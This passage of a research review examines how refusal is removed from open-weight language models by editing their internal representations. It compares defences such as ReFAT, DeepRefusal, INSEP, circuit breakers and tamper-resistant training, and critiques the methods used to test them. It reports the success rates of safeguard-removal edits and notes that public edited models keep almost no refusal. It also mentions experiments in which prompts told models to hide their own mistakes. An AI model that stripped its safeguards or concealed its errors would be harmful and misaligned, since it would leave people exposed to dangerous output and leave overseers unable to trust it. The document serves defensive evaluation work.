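That count assumes the search is equally noisy at every refusal level, but a model that refuses almost nothing has less room to vary than one that refuses half of all requests. When Young allowed for this, only the increase in OLMo after direction-based edits still had an interval that excluded zero. He couldn't tell from the repeated runs which assumption is better. Those runs also came from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, so he had to assume that larger models vary by a similar amount.

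The Gemma increase after direction-based edits depends on the 200 malicious-code requests that Young compiled. On these, the newer Gemma model kept 49.3 points more refusal than the older one. On the 772 requests from public collections, it kept 6.8 points less. The overall figure is just the weighted average:

(200 × 49.3 − 772 × 6.8) / 972 ≈ 4.7

Part of this contrast existed before editing. The unedited newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 27 points higher than its predecessor's on code requests and about 6 points lower on public ones. The newer model in the larger Qwen pair also improved far more on code requests (43 points) than on public ones (5 points). Developers may have trained newer models specifically against malicious code, in which case the mix of topics in a test can determine whether a new release looks more robust. The OLMo increase doesn't depend on the mix in this way,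 since it was 45 points on public requests and 5 on code requests.

One failed edit also inflates the Gemma average. A direction-based edit left the newer model refusing 90% of requests, compared with 89% before editing. Excluding this result changes the average from a 5-point increase to a 1-point decrease. The optimised edit reduced refusals in the same model to 0.6%, so the failure reflects the direction-based edit more than the model.

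These results give the software developer's claim some support in OLMo and weaker support in Gemma. In both pairs, the optimised edit worked better on the newer release than the direction-based edits did. The result for the larger Qwen pair goes against the claim, but it depends on a single optimised edit, after which the model still refused 40% of the requests. A publicly available version that someone else made by the same method refused only 26%.

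It's also unclear why the newer OLMo model resisted direction-based edits. Both OLMo models rescale each layer's output in a way that restores part of a removed direction. This rescaling explains little of the difference between the two releases, since correcting one of the edits for it narrowed the gap only from 61 to 57 points. The releases also differ in their training and parts of their architecture, and Young did not test which difference was responsible. The comparison therefore doesn't show that better safety fine-tuning made the newer model more resistant.

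### What a more determined editor could do

All of these refusal rates come from the best edit that a limited search found without changing the model's predictions on harmless requests too much. Someone with more time, or more tolerance for side effects, could remove more refusals, so Young treats the remaining refusal as an upper bound. The searches were also fairly short. On a single high-end processor, a typical search of a larger model took 18 minutes for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for the optimised one.

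Young tested eight edited models that other people had published, based on five of the models in his study. Four of them refused less often than his own best edit of the same model. His best edit of the newer OLMo model had a refusal rate of 10.8%, compared with 0.7% for a public version. For the newer of the larger Qwen models, the rates were 14.0% and 1.4%.

Those four public models had moved further from their originals on harmless requests, with an average divergence per token of 0.085 to 0.151, compared with 0.042 to 0.060 for Young's best edits. But their average benchmark scores stayed within 1 point of the originals'. So the best evidence of increasing resistance concerns a model from which someone had already removed nearly all refusal, with almost no measured loss of ability.

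A comparison with a limited budget can still show that one kind of edit has become less effective under fixed conditions, which may matter to a developer choosing between training methods. But it can't show that a released model is safe from editing.

### Models of different sizes

Young cites a survey of 24 open-weight models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, as evidence about size. In that survey, *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same direction-based procedure to all the models. They work for Cracken AI, a company that wants models to assist with authorised security testing, so they designed the edit to remove cybersecurity refusals in particular.

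They conclude that susceptibility depends on the model and not on its size. The refusal rate fell by 22.8 points for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but did not fall for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 series, it fell by 38.9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 1.4 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

These examples show that size doesn't determine the outcome, but it may still have some influence. Hadetskyi and colleagues sort the models into three tiers of susceptibility. Nine of the 12 smallest models are in the most susceptible tier, compared with three of the 12 largest. If size were irrelevant, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Something else could explain the association, however. The sample contains several models from each of a few developers, and a fixed procedure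 may suit small models better.

According to the survey, the type of safety training and the architecture are the best predictors of susceptibility. The evidence on training is hard to interpret because most of the training methods listed belong to a single developer, so any effect of the method could equally come from the developer's data or model design. The two Qwen3 models above are listed with the same method but differ by more than 37 points.

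The survey's "resistant" label is also narrow, since Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge that other tools can remove refusal from these models, though across all topics and not only the targeted one. The survey puts a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model in its resistant tier, with a loss of under 1 point. Young edited the next version, which is the same size, and cut its refusal rate from 74% to between 4% and 29%. Hadetskyi and colleagues also counted refusals by matching phrases, which is unreliable on edited models.

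Even in susceptible models, the edit was less selective than intended. Averaged over all 24 models, refusal rates fell by 15.5 percentage points on cybercrime and by 22.3 points on misinformation, which the edit did not target. The edit was most selective in Kimi K2. On the company's own requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 100% to 7% for cybersecurity and stayed at 100% for explicit content, but it also fell to 44% for privacy violations. On requests from public collections, its refusal rate for cybercrime fell only from 88% to 51%. The edit seems to have worked best on requests similar to those used to make it.

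*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026), a preprint from another company, Continuum AI, reports that editing a 320-billion-parameter model reduced refusal by 41 to 89 points across seven benchmarks, with no detected loss of ability. The edit was less effective on some categories of content.

Size more clearly affects what an edited model can do. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, covers Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning or by ablating refusal. Scores on the biology part of WMDP rose with model size, and the larger models kept or improved their scores after removal. The researchers also reworded dangerous questions so that the models had to answer in their own words. The original models tended to refuse these questions, while the modified ones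 mostly complied.

### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can build safety into a model's pretraining text as well as fine-tune for it afterward. The Safety Pretraining project did this with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and released versions trained on different mixtures of data. It trained one version only on text that a classifier had rated safe. For others, it added unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material, tags marking harmful content, or example refusals. A final version combined all of these.

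*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) edited six of these versions and four other open-weight models. Each model received 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit, and GPT-5 labelled the answers. Of the six versions, the one with all the ingredients lost the least refusal. The version with only safe and rewritten text had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before editing, but it lost many of those refusals afterwards. A high refusal rate before editing is therefore a poor predictor of how much refusal will remain.

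Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining safety ingredients spreads safety across the model's representations, so that removing one direction takes away less of it, but their experiment doesn't measure that spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is fragile, but none of the six versions had refusals as its only safety ingredient. The version that added refusals to safe and rewritten text held up better than the same mixture without refusals.

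The ranking is uncertain. With 50 requests, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the study reports no error bars. Judging by the names of the released models, the most robust version also appears to have been fine-tuned on a later dataset than the other five, which could account for some of its advantage.

A more serious doubt is whether the edit targets refusal. According to the paper's description, the procedure subtracts each group's own average from its representations and then finds the direction of greatest variation. The subtraction removes the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, which is what a refusal direction is supposed to capture. The edit did reduce refusal in several models, so either the direction it found overlaps with the refusal direction or the description is inaccurate. Even so, a model could keep refusing in this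 test because the edit targeted the wrong direction.

This affects how to read another of the study's findings, that Qwen3 14B lost no refusal at all. Hadetskyi and colleagues, who did use the difference of averages, also found that this model barely changed, which makes it more plausible that the model really resists simple edits. That resistance does not extend to the whole series, since their edit removed much of the refusal from the 8-billion-parameter version. Llama 3.3, the largest of the four other models that Agnihotri and colleagues edited, has 70 billion parameters and lost more refusal than GLM-4, which has 9 billion.

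### Official and institute tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that safeguards can be "quickly and cheaply removed" from open-weight models. An independent study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI supports this. According to the university's announcement, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, researchers bypassed the safety protections of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested by modifying them. Modification includes methods other than editing representations, so the study is evidence about open-weight safeguards in general.

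*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports a pilot test in which Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorist activity. Two models that had been modified to remove their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals. The testers asked each question once and used no jailbreaks, so the test was fairly easy for the unmodified models.

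Neither the Waterloo result nor the terrorism pilot measures how refusal changes from one release to the next, and neither does an official test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Kimi K3 trailed leading American closed models in cyber capability. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, they tested the version that Moonshot served to users, with its safety training intact, and that training did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Someone editing the model's representations might therefore have little refusal left to remove in this area.

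*Guardrails Under Test* adds that no major laboratory publishing open weights has said whether its newest large models resist having their refusals removed, and it calls for such tests before release. Based on his results, Young proposes testing at least one direction-based and one optimised edit, each run at least twice, using held-out requests from more than one source and at least two automatic judges. He would also report results at more than one limit on output change, check the model's abilities and have people label a sample of the answers. These tests would not cover fine-tuning attacks, which someone with the weights could use instead.

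## Trials of training meant to resist editing

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall or fix the copies other people have downloaded, so any protection against editing has to be in the weights before release. Editors can then try one edit after another. To test this protection, researchers train a model to resist editing, edit both the trained model and the original, and compare how often each gives harmful answers.

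### Refusing without the refusal direction

Ordinary safety fine-tuning rewards a model for refusing. If one direction in its internal representations is enough to produce the refusal, this training does not push the model to learn a second way to refuse. Several defences do so by removing the direction during training, so that the model is rewarded for refusing without it.

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, call their version ReFAT. They compute the refusal direction as a difference of averages, remove it while the model processes some of the harmful training requests, and adjust the weights so that the model refuses anyway. They compute the direction again every few training steps, because it moves as the weights change. Training minimises a loss with three parts:

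loss = p·L(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − p)·L(refusal, direction intact) + L(helpful answer to a harmless request)

L is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the desired answer, and p is the probability of removing the direction. The last part is meant to preserve ordinary helpfulness.

A backup way of refusing helps against ablation only if the difference of averages fails to capture it. Suppose harmless requests have the representation (0,0), every harmful request has (3,3), and the model refuses when either number exceeds 1. The second number is a backup for the first, but the difference of averages is (3,3), so ablating that direction sets both numbers to zero and the model stops refusing. If instead half the harmful requests have (3,0) and half have (0,3), the difference of averages is (1.5, 1.5). Ablating that direction turns (3,0) into (1.5, −1.5), and the model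 still refuses because the first number exceeds 1.

The table shows ReFAT's results. Attack success is the average verdict of three judges on 400 harmful requests. The last column is the share of 100 harmless but harmful-looking requests that the model answered.

| Model | Original, ablated | Ordinary refusal training, ablated | ReFAT, ablated | MMLU, original → ReFAT | Look-alikes answered, original → ReFAT |
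|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 | 97.2% → 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 | 92.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 | 89.2% → 88.7% |

The often-quoted fall from 53% to 10% is therefore accurate for Llama 3 8B. The judges also rated 10.4% of the original model's answers harmful without any attack, so the defended model did no worse after ablation than the original did before it. Mistral answered fewer of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but ordinary refusal training caused the same drop, so the ablation step was probably not responsible. The training data also included 150 such prompts, which would have helped limit over-refusal.

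In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar method called DeepRefusal. (A different group made SORRY-Bench.) They compute the direction once, from the original model, and remove it at random layers and tokens during training. They also train the model to refuse after its answer has begun with harmful text, an idea from Qi and colleagues.

Their headline figure is a cut in attack success of about 95%. This covers four models and six kinds of attack, most of them prompts, so it should not be read as a result for ablation. Adding up the success rates in their main table before and after training gives a cut of 91%. Under ablation alone, success fell from 92.5% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9% to zero in Gemma 7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% in Llama 2 7B. (A second table gives 3.3% for Llama 3 at what appears to be the same setting.)

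DeepRefusal left the MMLU score of Llama 3 8B almost unchanged and lowered its GSM8K score from 75.4 to 72.4. MT-Bench, on which a judge rates ordinary conversation out of 10, fell from 6.89 to 5.94. Over-refusal depended on how often training removed the direction:

| Probability of removal in training | Attack success under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
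| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Most of the protection appears between 0.3 and 0.5, and higher values mainly make the model refuse more harmless requests. At 0.5, it refused 28.5% of 200 harmless requests chosen to look harmful. That is 8.5 percentage points more than when it was trained on the same data without removal, a difference of about two standard errors.

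Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. ART ablates the model during training and makes harmful text less probable in the ablated version, whereas ReFAT makes refusals more probable. In Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced ablation's success rate from 93% to 49% but raised refusals of ordinary harmless instructions from 0% to 11%. In Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate from 99% to 65%. Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt, and it protects less than ReFAT and DeepRefusal did in the trials of those two methods.

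### Longer refusals

A standard refusal is short and nearly always uses the same few phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction. They had GPT-4o write 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. They then fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with answers.

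| Model | Original: refusal before → after ablation | Extended refusals: before → after ablation | MMLU cost of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 1.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 1.3 points |

Refusal rates fell by at most 9.1 points in the defended models, within the paper's claimed limit of 10%. They fell by 78 to 80 points in the original models, at the top of the paper's 70 to 80% range. For each model, Abu Shairah and colleagues tried many directions and kept the one that removed the most refusal while at least 70% of answers stayed coherent, so they did not favour the defence by choosing a weak edit.

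The refusal score is imprecise because the judge labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, and a muddled answer can count as safe. After ablation, 10.9% of the defended Llama model's answers were incoherent. Even if the judge had counted all of these as refusals, about 82% of answers would still have been coherent and safe, so incoherence does not explain the result. A larger gap is that the trial did not measure over-refusal. A model trained on thousands of long refusals might start giving them to harmless questions.

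Ablation also harmed two of the defended models more than it harmed their originals. The defended Llama lost 4.6 points on MMLU, compared with 0.7 for the original, and perplexity nearly doubled in the smallest Qwen model, from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with other functions. This would help a defender, because an editor who removed the remaining refusals would probably get a worse model.

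It is less certain whether the training spreads refusal over many directions. Ablation reduced the distance between harmful and harmless requests less in the defended models than in the original ones (by 13% compared with 38% in Qwen2.5 1.5B), so the removed direction accounted for less of the difference in the defended models. This does not show how many other directions account for the rest. Young cites a study of another 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in a few dimensions. A defence can therefore work against one edit without spreading refusal over many directions.

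### Hiding the direction

Another group of defences leaves refusal as it is and tries to stop an editor from finding it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights so that the model stores its refusal signal under random aliases, then corrects the weights that read the signal so that behaviour stays the same. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the refusal score after ablation by only 2.16 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than half a point. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the refusal score by 14.70 points but reduced ability more. The rate of harmful output stayed similar to the baseline's, which suggests that many of the extra refusals replaced harmless answers.

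In decoy direction optimisation, the developer adds a strong artificial signal that also separates harmful from harmless requests, so that the editor removes this decoy and leaves refusal in place. According to Young, the method's developers report that it cut the success rate of an automated edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Young also describes a defence that lets the edit remove refusal but makes the edited model answer most hazardous requests with falsified information. Most judges would miss this benefit because a convincing wrong answer looks like harmful compliance, so a trial would have to check whether the answers are correct, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics.

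Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the editor measures. The authors work at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase. Their training lowers the *separability* of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction:

d = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

If harmful requests average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 2, and each group has a variance of 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 4.5 and 3.5 lowers d to 0.5. Halving every value leaves d unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both fall to a quarter, so the model cannot lower d just by shrinking its representations. Other parts of the loss keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Each step trains on the requests that are still easiest to separate.

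A model can keep refusing harmful requests even when its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests have the same average. Suppose some internal number is 0 for harmless requests, 3 for half of the harmful ones and −3 for the other half, and the model refuses whenever the number is above 2 or below −2. Both averages are zero, so their difference gives the editor no direction to remove, but the model still refuses only the harmful requests.

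On Qwen2.5 7B, the harm score (from 0 to 1) after ablation was 0.05 with INSEP and 0.80 without it. The MMLU score was unchanged, and over-refusal was 6.4%, compared with 5.1% in the original model.

All of these defences depend on the editor looking for a direction. The optimised edit in Young's comparison of model releases involves no such search, and he points out that these defences may lose their value against edits of that kind.

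### Disrupting harmful output

Zou and colleagues introduced *circuit breakers* in 2024. This training method changes the representations that a model forms while it produces harmful text, so that a harmful answer breaks down once it has begun. In principle the method should still work if refusal is removed, because it acts on the harmful answer and does not depend on the model refusing.

The results under ablation vary widely. Xie and colleagues tested circuit breakers against two versions of ablation. On Llama 3 8B, the first version had an attack success rate of 1.2% and the second 48.0%. On Llama 2 7B, the rates were 66.0% for the first and 7.9% for the second. A trial that used only one version could therefore have reported either near-complete protection or very little.

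Xie and colleagues also criticise circuit breakers for producing gibberish, and they report that the method cut Llama 3's GSM8K score from 75.44 to 42.84. That figure is probably a misprint, because the MMLU and GSM8K scores they list for Llama 3 with circuit breakers match those they list for Mistral to two decimal places. Brugere and colleagues do find incoherence in one case. In one set of results, their version of Mistral 7B with circuit breakers had a harm score of 0.011, but 62% of its answers were coherent.

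For a company that runs its own model, gibberish is a poor substitute for a clear refusal. Gibberish is less of a problem for a developer who mainly worries about people editing the weights, as long as it replaces only harmful answers.

### Defences built for fine-tuning attacks

Tamper-resistant training (TAR) is meant to protect a model against further training on harmful examples. At each step, the developer simulates such an attack on a copy of the model, measures how harmful the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would have less effect. *Self-destructing* models, such as SEAM, are trained so that changes that make them more harmful also make them worse at everything else.

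Kuo and colleagues tested whether these models also withstand ablation, which involves no harmful training. They compared five such defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Ablation succeeded on 79% to 98% of harmful requests in the defended models and on 99% in the undefended one. The defences had limited success even against fine-tuning, the attack they were made for, which succeeded 50% to 76% of the time with a defence and 77% without one.

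Kuo and colleagues arrived at the 79% to 98% range by counting a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the edit produced a harmful answer. That measure suits an attacker who can keep trying, but it overstates how often a single edited model would answer harmfully. The results also seem to depend heavily on the choice of judge. TAR's figure is 83% in this comparison but 26% in their main experiment, which used requests from the same collection but a different judge. On HarmBench requests, they report 33% for TAR in one table and 77% in another that is supposed to show the same test.

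TAR was still clearly the stronger of the two defences in the main experiment. Attacks on the model defended by SEAM succeeded 73% to 96% of the time across three collections of requests, close to the 85% to 97% for the undefended model. But TAR lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, a far larger drop than ablation caused in any trial that measured it. TAR may appear safer partly because a much weaker model gives fewer answers that a judge would call harmful.

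Kuo and colleagues' explanation for the overall result is that these defences were designed on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, when pretraining has already supplied much of that knowledge. Adding ART to TAR reduced the success rate of ablation from 83% to 67% and that of fine-tuning from 50% to 43%. ART alone did about as well against ablation, at 65%, but gave no protection against fine-tuning. The combination gave the best balance of protection against the two attacks, though it is still far from safe.

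### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust safety for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge, because a refusal only withholds it. The most direct way is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining text. Editing a model's refusals cannot reveal a fact that its weights do not contain.

Filtering the training data has different weaknesses. Someone can supply the missing material in a document or train the model on it after release. Much hazardous knowledge also overlaps with ordinary biology, chemistry and computer security, so a broad filter would make the model less useful to legitimate researchers, while a narrow one might leave enough for a capable model to work out the rest. Filtering also has to happen before the most expensive stage of training, so it is hard to try several versions.

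Agnihotri and colleagues compared safety-pretrained models by their refusal rates. These rates cannot show whether filtering the training data works, because a model that doesn't refuse may still lack the knowledge to give a dangerous answer. The right test would remove refusal first, then measure hazardous knowledge, for example with WMDP, against a model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. It would also measure how quickly further training restores that knowledge.

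### Steering as a defence

Steering can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. A company can steer its model towards refusal while the model runs, as in AlphaSteer, or correct other bad behaviour the same way. The usual objection is that constant steering makes the model's text worse.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tried to avoid this by changing only the tokens that need it. They first found a direction v that separates honest from dishonest answers, and a boundary m between the two groups along it. Their first selective method moves a token's representation to a target value s, but only if it falls on the dishonest side:

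x′ = x + (s − v·x)·v if v·x < m, and x′ = x otherwise

With m = 2 and s = 5, a token at 1 moves to 5 and a token at 3 stays at 3. Ordinary steering by 4 would move them to 5 and 7. A second method reflects the token across the boundary, so tokens barely on the wrong side change very little. A token at 1 moves to 3, while one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1.

The main test used system prompts that told a model to behave badly. In one set, the model had made a mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a flaw in someone's code, and the prompt told it to deflect questions about the mistake. The other set told it to be dismissive towards people in distress. Steering brought Llama 3.3 70B's honesty to 62–77 out of 100 and its compassion to 71–78, as scored by a judge model. Coherence was 87–95, partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence.

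The better evidence for selective steering is its comparison with uniform steering. All the methods restored honesty and compassion to a similar degree, but uniform steering reduced general ability the most and led to much more repetition in long conversations. Steering along the honesty direction also helped when the dishonesty came from harmful fine-tuning instead of a prompt. The experiments did not test refusal, so they do not show whether steering would stop harmful answers.

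Defensive steering is useful mainly to a company that serves a model on its own computers, because it does not protect weights that someone else runs. The steering is a step in the software that runs the model, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out, just as they can leave out a system prompt. A developer could write a constant steering vector into the weights, but an editor could then change it like any other part of the model.

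### What a sound trial requires

Most of the successes above were reported by the defence's own designers. Brugere and colleagues provide the broadest independent check of the other methods, though they are also promoting their own, INSEP. They retrained six published defences and INSEP on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and tested them all with the same five attacks.

They combined the results in one score, so that a defence could not do well by breaking the model:

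score = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B. Directness is the share of answers that address the question. Taking the lowest of the three measures in the middle means that a low refusal rate cannot offset gibberish.

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Highest harm in any attack | Over-refusal | Coherence | MMLU | Score |
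|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 5% | 99% | 78.2 | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 6% | 100% | 78.3 | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 6% | 98% | 77.7 | 0.61 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 5% | 99% | 78.5 | 0.46 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.12 | 33% | 54% | 66.3 | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 4% | 99% | 78.2 | 0.29 |

Refusal aliases had the lowest average harm over the five attacks, at 0.06, but only 53% of the model's answers addressed the question, and the model kept 85% of its original MMLU score. The combined score is (1 − 0.06) × 0.53 × 0.85, or 0.42, which is worse than having no defence. A trial therefore has to report ability and over-refusal alongside harm, for the same model at the same setting.

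ReFAT's poor result is hard to reconcile with the original trial. It scored below the undefended model on five of the eight models. Yu and colleagues tested different models, and settings that suit one model may not suit another. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and ablation still succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama 3 8B. But that variant lost most of its resistance to answers that begin with harmful text, which DeepRefusal's other training should have provided, so something else may have gone wrong. ReFAT's 10% is a real result, but it comes from one trained model and nobody else has reproduced it yet.

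A defence's settings can change its ranking. Circuit breakers scored 0.46 on Qwen2.5 7B with their published settings and 0.76 after Brugere and colleagues searched for better ones. A fair trial therefore requires tuning the competing defences as carefully as the new one. It also requires training each defence more than once, since the score for refusal aliases had a standard error of 0.20 over three training runs.

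INSEP came first on average, with 0.80 across the eight models against 0.47 for the undefended ones. The comparison favoured it in some ways. One of the five attacks forces the model to begin its answer with a compliant phrase, and only INSEP's training prepares a model for that. Leaving this attack out would not change the order at the top for Qwen2.5 7B. The requests used to compute the editor's direction also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. Brugere and colleagues say that the defence still worked when the two sets were separate, but they did not test fine-tuning or an editor who searches for a new direction on the defended model.

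That last omission matters because people who edit a model can usually find out how its developer defended it. A trial should therefore include attacks that use this knowledge and judge the defense by the strongest one, because an attacker needs only one that works. According to Young, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) found that small changes in an attack's configuration can reverse a claim of durability. The two ablation results for circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, 1.2% and 48.0%, show how large such a reversal can be.

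More than one judge is necessary for the same reason. The figures for TAR, 26% and 83%, are too far apart to call it resistant or vulnerable based on one classifier. Yu and colleagues averaged the results of three judges, which reduces the influence of any one, but reporting each judge's results separately would also show how much they disagree.

Edits of this kind can be useful to evaluators even outside tests of a defence. According to Brugere and colleagues, Che and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that tampering gives conservative estimates of a model's worst-case capability. An evaluator who only tries prompts learns what those prompts can elicit, and someone may later find a better one. Removing refusal first shows more directly what the model can do, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

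The argument applies to closed models too, because their developers have the weights and can edit a copy for testing. It holds only if the edit succeeds without damaging the model. An evaluator could underestimate how dangerous a model is if the model was trained to resist tampering, or if the edit ruins its ability to write code. It would reduce that risk to try several edits and some fine-tuning, and to check the edited model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.
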